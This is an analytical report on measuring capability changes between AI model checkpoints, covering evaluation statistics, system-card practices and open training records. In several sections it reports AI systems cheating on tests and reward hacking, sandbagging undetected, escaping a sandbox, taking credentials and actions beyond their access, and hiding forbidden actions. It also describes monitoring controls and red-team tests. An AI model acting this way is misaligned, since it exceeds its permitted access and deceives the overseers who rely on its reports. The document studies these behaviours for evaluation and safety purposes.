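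On that reading, a 70% score has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points if all 105 attempts were independent. If the model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the others, the 105 attempts would give only as much information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 10 points. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is less than three points, which is smaller than either standard error, and The Decoder describes it as within the margin of error.

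A disagreement about scoring can matter far more than chance. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests.

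METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved the tasks honestly, which may be untrue. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for a different skill from the one the tasks were meant to measure.

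The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, even though the weights did not change. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research work, based partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI shared. A later checkpoint with the same technical ability could get a very different score just by cheating less or hiding its cheating better.

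### Better ways to compare two checkpoints

The most effective way to reduce noise is to give both checkpoints the same tasks and compare their results task by task. Some samples of tasks are harder than others, which adds noise to each checkpoint's average score. Subtracting one checkpoint's result from the other's on each task cancels most of that noise. The standard error of the difference is √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between them. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the standard error of the difference is about 14 points if the scores are uncorrelated and about 6 points if their correlation is 0.8.

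Tasks that are hard for one checkpoint of a model should mostly be hard for another, so paired analysis, which compares the two task by task, should work particularly well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Wang showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis. Results for individual tasks also reveal losses that an average hides. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

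Pairing can't help much with AISI's range results, because two ranges are only two tasks. A thousand attempts at "The Last Ones" would measure each checkpoint's success rate on that network very precisely, but would give almost no evidence about whether the newer checkpoint is better at attacking other networks.

Evaluators can calculate error bars by hierarchical resampling, which AISI uses for its time horizons. They draw a random set of tasks, allowing repeats, and then a random set of attempts at each chosen task. They calculate the time horizon from the resampled data and repeat the process 1,000 times. The error bar spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing tasks first keeps attempts at the same task together, so the error bar reflects uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts.

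Retesting the old checkpoint alongside the new one is a useful control. If the old checkpoint's score has moved since the first round, the cause must be chance or a change in something other than the weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. It also uses equivalence tests, which, unlike Fisher's test, can support a claim that two checkpoints perform the same. The tester decides in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then has to show that the whole plausible range of differences lies within that limit. The Mythos Preview counts would fail any sensible version of this test, because their interval runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better.

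Partial credit gives more information per attempt than pass/fail scoring, but the steps are not independent, because a model that never gets past step 10 cannot attempt step 11. Ten attempts at 32 steps are therefore still a sample of ten rather than 320. AISI's charts show the range from the lowest to the highest result at each token budget. This range is not a confidence interval, and it tends to widen as the number of runs grows.

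For collections of many tasks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts. This filters out most lucky successes. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve a task at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time. The paper separately measures reliability, which is the success rate on tasks within reach. It found that progress across model generations came mainly from greater reach and reliability, while token savings were less consistent.

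Cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular, divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If every attempt at "The Last Ones" cost $80, three completions in ten would mean about $267 per success, and six would mean about $133. Counting failed attempts is important because an improved model solves some hard tasks that take longer, which can raise a median time that covers only successful runs.

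### When a test runs out of difficulty

Careful statistics cannot detect a difference between checkpoints if the tasks are too easy. AISI's narrow cyber suite, the self-contained tasks it uses to estimate cyber time horizons, is now too easy for the strongest models. To estimate a horizon, AISI plots a model's success rate against the time a human expert needs for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes, which means its estimated success rate was 80% on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The method requires tasks that the model often fails, because without them AISI can't tell where the success rate begins to drop.

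Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more, which gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 61% on the share of similar long tasks it could solve. A checkpoint that could solve 80% of such tasks would still solve all six about a quarter of the time. Two checkpoints could therefore differ substantially and both solve all six, and further attempts at the same tasks would not reveal the difference.

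The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the six longest. If some of those tasks take half as long as AISI assumes, the estimated horizon will be too long even if AISI counted every success correctly.

AISI says that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed too often for it to calculate time horizons. But the cap also shortens the estimated horizons. Raising it to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's estimated horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At AISI's February estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months, that sixfold difference equals about a year of progress. The horizons of two checkpoints can be compared only if both were tested with the same cap, and even then a gain may mean that the newer one uses fewer tokens to do the same work.

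Longer and harder tasks would produce failures again, but they take time to build, and each attempt costs more. In the meantime, measures of effort can help. On Zero Energy, the two Astra versions had equal pass rates, but their running times differed.

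## What developers measure while a model is being trained

A developer can give every checkpoint it saves the same test, with the same tools and token budget. Outside testers see only the one or two checkpoints the developer sends them. The public learns about the developer's tests mainly from system cards, and the developer decides what to report in them. A card can show that two checkpoints from one training run behaved differently, but it rarely includes a score for each checkpoint, so readers usually cannot tell when an ability appeared or how fast it grew.

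### The versions behind one system card

By default, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports results from the final checkpoint with safeguards on, but much of its evidence on catastrophic risk is an exception.

| Evidence in the card | Version it came from |
|---|---|
| Most benchmarks and tests of behaviour | The final checkpoint, with safeguards |
| Automated tests on chemical and biological weapons | Several checkpoints, with and without safeguards; Anthropic reports the highest score |
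| Expert probing and human trials on the same weapons | An earlier checkpoint, without safeguards |
| Outside tests of cyberattack and AI research skills | An early checkpoint |
| Behaviour comparison with competitors' models | An earlier checkpoint |
| Examples of mistakes in research work | Various checkpoints |
| The most severe incidents | Earlier checkpoints |

Reporting the highest score makes sense when a developer is deciding whether a model is still below a dangerous level. A lower score can be misleading because the model was unlucky on one test, or because a late stage of training hid an ability that an attacker might restore.

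The highest score is also partly due to chance. If five equally able checkpoints take a test with a standard error of 3 points, the best of their scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. With ten checkpoints, the excess is about 4.6 points. Reporting the highest score errs on the side of caution, but the highest scores on different tests may come from different checkpoints, and they don't show whether an ability rose or fell during training.

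Mythos Preview scored 0.81 on one long task about acquiring and assembling a virus. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, so the choice of checkpoint may have determined whether the model exceeded that threshold. This made little practical difference because Anthropic already applies its protections against known weapons to its most capable new models by default.

### When an earlier checkpoint stands in for the released one

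Trials with human participants take so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier checkpoint. In one, biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the ten who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

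Anthropic chose this checkpoint using automated test scores and its staff's knowledge of how the checkpoints differed. Because the earlier checkpoint and the released model scored similarly on the automated tests, Anthropic is confident that their dangerous abilities were similar. The result also left some margin, since the released model would have had to cut the participants' errors by more than half to reach the notable level.

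The automated tests may not measure what matters in a trial. On some of them, a better checkpoint could score only slightly higher. Mythos Preview, for example, scored 0.94 on a second virology task. Experts who probed the model also found that it elaborated on users' flawed plans instead of challenging them. Training it to challenge such plans could make it much more useful to a novice over 16 hours while barely changing its score on a multiple-choice test.

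The outside cyber tests show how testing an earlier checkpoint in place of a newer one can mislead. The card doesn't name the tester, but the results match AISI's April findings, in which the first checkpoint completed the corporate range but not the industrial one. Anthropic wrote that the failure on the industrial range limited the size of the improvement over older models. If the tester was AISI, that limit applied only to the first checkpoint, because the newer one later completed the industrial range.

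Anthropic's own capture-the-flag tests on the final checkpoint couldn't have revealed this difference, because Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges on every attempt.

The evidence on AI research is even harder to tie to one version. Anthropic based its judgment that Mythos Preview could not substitute for its researchers mainly on its staff's experience of working with several checkpoints of the model. The card gives examples of mistakes from various checkpoints, and Anthropic believes these mistakes represent lasting problems. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

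An outside test of research ability also used an early checkpoint. The checkpoint rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. Limited time restricted how many experiments the checkpoint could run, so its result is a lower bound.

### Anthropic's later cards

Anthropic kept the same default in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Readers therefore see mostly final results, while Anthropic bases its judgement on a longer series of results.

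For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests on chemical and biological weapons. It skipped expert probing and human trials because Opus 4.8 was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already judged to be below the threshold for novel weapons. But the human trials of Mythos Preview had used an earlier checkpoint. Applying their results to Opus 4.8 therefore requires two comparisons on automated tests, one between the earlier checkpoint and the released Mythos Preview, and one between the released model and Opus 4.8.

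Grading errors can distort such comparisons. One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the safety screening at gene synthesis companies. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's low score mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. A reader relying on the scores alone would have inferred a large jump in a dangerous skill, though Anthropic doesn't use this test for threshold decisions.

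The September card covers one set of weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. For each section of the card, Anthropic states which version it evaluated, so readers can separate the effect of safeguards from that of ability. It also gives outside testers versions with and without the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests.

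### The dispute over OpenAI's o1

A public argument about which checkpoint a system card describes began in December 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI (2024) presented the card's results as applying to the whole o1 family and warned that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly". On some tests, o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the previous model in the series. For example, o1 avoided unsafe answers to a set of difficult harmful requests 92% of the time, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview.

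An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. OpenAI later revised the card. It said that it had tested a near-final checkpoint and that the results still applied because the later changes were incremental.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI for not saying, in the o1 system card it published the day it released the model, that much of the data came from a weaker checkpoint. The tests were meant to find dangerous abilities before people could use the model, and tests of a weaker version might miss them. OpenAI called its results a lower bound on the model's abilities, but deciding that a model is safe requires an upper bound. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI which results described which version and had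 received no substantive reply two days later.

Roon argued in defence that these tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to strictly measure its ability. A model that scores far below a threshold will probably stay below it after a small improvement, even if the published figures are slightly out of date. OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for cyber and autonomous work and "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz suspected that some ratings were one level too low, but said he would be surprised if o1 belonged in the "high" category. If a developer had to repeat weeks of tests after every minor change, it would always release a model older than its best one.

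The strength of the defence depends on what an incremental change can do. Better instruction following doesn't teach a model new facts about pathogens, but it can matter a lot in long tasks with tools. When METR tested o1's ability to work autonomously, it judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly.

Suppose a checkpoint succeeds on 30% of tasks and 70% of its failures are spurious. If further training turns half of those spurious failures into successes, the pass rate rises to about 55% without any gain in the model's knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's argument is therefore stronger for dangerous knowledge than for autonomous work or hacking.

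In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, since it can change a model after release. A score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ from the one in Sol's own card even if both are correct.

OpenAI also dates its corrections. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, it changed Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. Without the correction note, a reader comparing two copies of the card might have thought the scores came from different checkpoints.

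### Why some dangers come before release

The o1 argument was about whether the tests covered the model the public received. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that even a perfect test of the released model comes too late for some dangers. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because their main risk is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company.

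METR gives three examples. Someone may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or the model may pursue goals its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The last could happen during training. Theft is especially hard to guard against through testing. A company can shut down a public service or stop its staff from using a model, but a thief can copy the weights as long as they exist.

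METR therefore asks developers, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It would also like them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public what they are doing. METR still thinks models need to be tested before release.

An early checkpoint may be less capable than later ones, so a developer that tests early has to keep testing as training continues if it wants the result to stay valid. METR does not discuss this drawback there.

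In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while OpenAI was running them through a cyber evaluation.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a checkpoint as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. For Mythos Preview, it added the kind of step METR had asked for, though it focused more on the model's behaviour than on its abilities. Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. The group replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests, and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important security keys.

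The model refused to steal either, even under pressure. The group found that the model sometimes falsely claimed to have completed steps or submitted proofs it knew were wrong, but they saw no evidence of coherent harmful goals. They recommended going ahead, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block.

The review missed the most serious problems, which were found only later. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It did so by gaining broad internet access, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs, including those of other users. In fewer than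 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. Its automated testing tools do not imitate very long working sessions well, and the behaviour tended to occur in those sessions. Many of the worst actions are so rare that testers need a very large number of transcripts to see one. Limiting access to a small group made the tests safer but less varied, and the 24-hour deadline encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models and to practise it on even earlier checkpoints.

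Some warning signs had appeared during training. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training process. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model being trained tried to get around network restrictions. In about 0.01%, it succeeded and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut in its task. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar cheating before internal use began, but could not tell how it would carry over to real work.

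### Behaviour that later training reduced

Anthropic changed the training several times in response to these problems. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, and nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier checkpoints. The final version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake, but the company has seen no clear case of it concealing what it had done.

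That absence is hard to interpret because the behaviour was already so rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. By the same calculation as for repeated failures on a cyber range, Anthropic would need about three million transcripts from the final version, none with a cover-up, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million. The final version also went into use last, so it had probably produced fewer transcripts than earlier versions when Anthropic wrote the card.

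There is better evidence that the more common behaviours improved, and Anthropic's training against these problems is a plausible cause. But Anthropic's account of the change still depends on its own monitoring, and it has not published rates for each checkpoint.

These incidents also show why a developer cannot treat an early checkpoint as harmless. According to Anthropic, even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but they were more dangerous because they were more capable and staff gave them harder work, wider access and less supervision. Some outside pilot users also had these versions, although Anthropic received no reports of serious incidents from them.

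### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to do so, and it released the model two days later.

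A model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a new test from 20 serious vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public more recently. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin on this test and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page.

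The change from "cannot rule out" to "meets" doesn't show that Astra improved during August. OpenAI says it gathered more evidence and ran more tests, which could have changed the verdict even if the checkpoint had stayed the same. The announcement doesn't specify which checkpoint first met the conditions, so readers can't tell how long a model with Critical abilities existed before the stronger safeguards were in place.

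OpenAI had begun tightening its controls after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. It stopped some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. Smaller-scale work then resumed under stricter rules, but some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August. So the name "Astra" already referred to more checkpoints than the one OpenAI was about to release.

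Under the new controls, OpenAI encrypts Astra checkpoints and limits who can access them. Monitoring covers every use of the model with tools, including its written reasoning, and alerts staff who can stop the work. A new version must pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff can use it. It then goes through a period of restricted use before becoming widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these rules until it did.

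In one of its alignment tests, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and hid a second, easier flag in the test infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that flag alone, even if it keeps failing at the assigned task. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attempted to get the hidden flag in 55.4% of cases. Astra never tried to get it, and solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time.

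Two further tests measured how a model reacts when something blocks it:

| Situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second AI model refuses permission for an action, and the tested model tries to get round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The working environment gives a warning or denies access, and the tested model looks for another way | 64% | 19% |

OpenAI built these two tests after Astra's training had ended, so it could not have trained the model to pass them. It warns that a score of zero does not prove Astra would respect every limit in real use. All three results compare Astra with an older model, so they don't show when in training Astra's behaviour improved.

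Other results make it harder to trust low scores on capability tests. Astra managed to underperform without its monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra hides messages in its written reasoning, and most of OpenAI's evidence on evading monitors comes from tests in which it instructed the model to try.

Testing several checkpoints can help detect deliberate underperformance, because an unexplained drop between two of them would be suspicious. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model look for deliberate underperformance and refusals in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The sample included transcripts from two partially trained checkpoints and the final one, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

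## What open training records show about how abilities change

System cards rarely give a score for each checkpoint, but a few open-model projects publish their checkpoints, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same test on all of them and see when the score rose or fell. These models are much smaller than Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so they show how abilities can change but not how fast a frontier model will improve.

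### Models with a public training history

Many researchers use Pythia, a family of language models from 2023 that each have 154 public checkpoints. One checkpoint comes from before training began, ten from the first 512 training steps (a step is one update of the weights), and the rest from every 1,000th step up to step 143,000. According to *Learning to Read Out* (2026), models of all sizes saw their training data in the same order, so researchers can compare a small and a large model after training on the same data. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds nine more training runs for each of five sizes, with different random starting conditions, which helps researchers see how much a result depends on those conditions.

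Public checkpoints for the newer OLMo family cover more of the training process. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints from three successive stages of Olmo 3, and seven from the instruction training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. But Olmo 3 has no public checkpoint between the start of training and step 1,000, and SmolLM3, another open model, has only about one per 94 billion tokens. An ability that grew steadily between two consecutive checkpoints would seem to appear all at once.

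Most leading open models come with their final weights but no intermediate checkpoints, as *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) points out, and outsiders get neither for closed models.

A mid-run checkpoint can also perform worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained from start to finish on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at those points in a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints consistently did worse, including at mathematics. A likely reason is that developers make the weight updates smaller towards the end of training, which lets the weights settle. An early checkpoint's score may therefore understate how well the model could perform if the developer finished training it from that point.

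### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) started a long dispute by claiming that some abilities appear only in larger models. It reported that on certain tasks, including multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks, models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and then do much better. If this is right, testers cannot predict these abilities by extrapolating from weaker models.

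Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring creates the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is exactly right. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, a model's probability of producing each correct token can improve smoothly while its exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

The choice of scoring method doesn't seem to explain every jump. The 2022 paper had already rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and measured the probability they gave to the right answer. This smoother measure also improved only after pre-training loss (how badly a model predicts the next token) fell below a certain level. This is especially relevant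 to checkpoints because loss falls during a single training run, whereas the original claim compared models of different sizes.

Two training runs with the same recipe can also end up with different abilities by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting conditions. The models' results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error.

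Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on a pass/fail measure but grows steadily on a finer one. Pass/fail results can matter for risk because a thief who completes most of the steps needed to reach a database still gets no data, but a finer measure can give earlier warning.

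### How small gains add up over 32 steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each of which succeeds with probability p regardless of earlier steps. The chance of completing the attack is p³². If p rises from 0.96 to 0.98, that chance rises from about 27% to about 52%. If the attack ends at the first failure, the average number of steps completed rises by a much smaller proportion.

| Success rate per step | Attacks completed | Average steps completed |
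|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 94% | 14% | 13.5 |
| 96% | 27% | 17.5 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 |

A modest improvement in general reliability could therefore double the completion rate, and the rate on "The Last Ones" roughly doubled between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints.

Real cyber ranges fit this model only loosely. Later steps may need a password the AI stole earlier, and several steps may need the same skill. Tokens used on one step are not available for the next. Some steps are much harder than others, and the AI can also retry a failed step or look for another route.

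The published results suggest that most attempts stopped at a few difficult steps, though ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. If every step were equally difficult, a model that completed 30% of its attacks would average about 12 steps in the attempts it failed. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged about 18. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.6's overall average of 16 steps would imply a completion rate of about 22%, but it completed none of its ten attempts.

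Improving a single bottleneck can raise the completion rate as much as a general improvement. If 31 of an attack's 32 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and the other succeeds 28% of the time, the model completes 27% of its attacks. Raising the success rate on that step to 54% raises the completion rate to 52%. Completion rates alone cannot show whether a checkpoint became slightly more reliable at every step or much better at one. Only the second kind of gain would disappear on a network without that obstacle.

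### Why neighbouring checkpoints get different scores

A score can also rise and fall between neighbouring checkpoints while the model is improving overall. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, traced this to two causes in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training is noisy because each update depends on the data used for it, so a checkpoint's weights may be unrepresentative of that stage of training. The test is also noisy, especially when the model gives only one answer to each question.

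To reduce the training noise, they averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints and tested the averaged model, while training continued from the original weights. If the noise in N checkpoints has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the noise in their average has variance

σ² ÷ N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Averaging five checkpoints removes 80% of the variance if they are uncorrelated, but only 40% if their correlation is 0.5. Wang and colleagues expect the correlation to be low because developers usually save checkpoints billions of tokens apart.

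To reduce the test noise, the researchers had the model answer each mathematics or coding question 16 times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. This also makes the test easier, because a model needs only one right answer in 16 tries. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where a model that keeps guessing will eventually be right.

Kendall's τ measures stability by comparing every pair of checkpoints. It is 1 if the later checkpoint always scores higher and 0 if it does so only half the time. For the largest model, τ averaged 0.65 across two mathematics and two coding tests. It rose to 0.73 with averaged checkpoints, 0.72 with 16 answers, and 0.81 with both. The later checkpoint therefore scored higher in about 83% of pairs under the ordinary method and in about 90% with both changes.

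Tests varied widely in how often later checkpoints outscored earlier ones. In one comparison on MATH, a set of competition problems, the later checkpoint scored higher in only 54% of pairs, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Averaging four checkpoints raised this share to 70%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the same averaging lowered the share slightly.

This kind of noise can mislead developers who use early scores to choose a model. Wang and colleagues pre-trained 12 small models with different settings for the last tenth of training, then fine-tuned them identically. Of the 66 pairs, 33 changed order after fine-tuning when the earlier ranking was based on one answer per question, compared with 15 when it was based on 16 answers.

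Larger models may have the same problem. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models from 150 million to 13 billion parameters and found no consistent link between size and stability. Scores fluctuated throughout training in every category except translation, and many individual answers kept switching between right and wrong. Over the last fifth of the 13B model's checkpoints, the standard deviation was 2.9 percentage points for the multiple-choice score but only 0.6 for the overall score, because ups and downs in different categories partly cancel out.

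Averaging checkpoints also made scores in that study steadier. But an averaged model is a new set of weights, and Wang and colleagues found that it can beat every checkpoint that went into it. Averaging is a good way to follow training progress, but a developer that plans to release a particular checkpoint still needs to test that checkpoint.

### Answers gained and lost in post-training

An average score can also rise while a model loses some of the answers it used to get right. Fine-tuning raised the score of OpenR1-7B, an open reasoning model, from 42.5% to 56.6% on a set of olympiad problems. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* that the fine-tuned model failed some problems the starting model had solved, amounting to 9.2% of the set. It must therefore have solved about 23% of the set that the starting model had failed.

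They also trained three models from Alibaba's open Qwen family on 4,000 mathematics problems, using either reinforcement learning or example answers, and saved eight checkpoints per run. The table shows their results for a 7B model after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Solved by the final checkpoint | Solved by at least one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.7% | 58.7% |
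| GPQA-Diamond | 33.8% | 74.7% |

Across all the runs, models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of a test's questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training. The highest figures exaggerate the loss of ability, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, and eight checkpoints guessing independently would get 90% of such questions right at least once. The figures for the other two tests are harder to explain by guessing.

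A further experiment gives better evidence that the checkpoints had different strengths. Li and colleagues compared 64 attempts by the final checkpoint with 64 attempts spread across all eight checkpoints. Spreading the attempts raised the share of problems solved at least once by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and by about 4 points on the 2025 problems. Both methods used the same number of attempts, so extra tries cannot explain these gains.

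Models that use tools show a similar pattern. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, used reinforcement learning to train a 3B Qwen model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and saved 100 checkpoints. The final checkpoint solved 2,808 held-out questions, but 62% more, 4,553, were each solved by at least three checkpoints. That threshold is not very strict, since a question that every checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of solving would meet it about 88% of the time.

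But some of the lost ability was recoverable. Bian and colleagues took the best checkpoint and trained it to imitate earlier checkpoints on problems those checkpoints had handled better. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 7.4 percentage points on three base models, after ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping.

### Coding skills that peaked and declined

Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Arctic-SWE*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models to fix bugs in real software projects. They tested the checkpoints on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, with four attempts at each. Their 4B model's score peaked at 64.2% at step 250, then fell 8.6 percentage points over the next 200 steps.

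The reward that the developers tracked during training fell by only 3.4% over the same period. Once the model had solved a task in all eight attempts, their software removed the task and counted it as solved from then on. By step 450, it had removed 48% of the tasks, and the tracked reward would not have fallen if the model had forgotten how to solve them.

Liu and colleagues considered whether the model had been lucky on the removed tasks. A model with a 90% chance of success per attempt gets eight in a row 43% of the time. They retested 900 removed tasks. The average reward was about 0.95 at step 350, which means the model had mastered nearly all of them, but it fell to 0.85 at step 500. Some of this drop came from badly formed or cut-off output, which became about ten times more common. On one of the three task collections, such output could account for at most 4 of the 10 points lost.

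A 9B model trained on the same tasks with the same settings forgot almost nothing, with an average reward of about 0.97 at both steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old skills while learning new ones. Most of their comparisons use one training run, and the best of many checkpoints scores high partly by luck, which exaggerates any later fall. The drop on the removed tasks is less likely to be luck because it appeared in all three collections.

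In an earlier run of the 4B model on a single task collection, scores varied even near the peak. Five checkpoints between steps 220 and 380 scored 60.1 to 62.0%, while the other checkpoints in that range scored 56.5 to 59.4%. If only one had been tested, the model's score could have differed by up to 5.5 points depending on which one it was.

The fastest change in the study was in how the model got its reward. In one run, Liu and colleagues left each project's version history in place, including the official fix. At step 10, about 5% of the 9B model's attempts used a command that could find later versions of the code. By step 200, 99% did, which added 0.30 to the average reward. Anyone comparing those two checkpoints in the same environment could have mistaken much of the gain for better programming.

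Published work on security training provides less evidence about when abilities change during training. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 486 successful attempts at capture-the-flag tasks, and compared the results with the original models. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) fine-tuned three model families on security work without running live challenges during training. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can show that it improved, but not whether it improved steadily or peaked along the way. Training on successful examples also doesn't show how the model would have changed under reinforcement learning.

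### When more pre-training makes the final model worse

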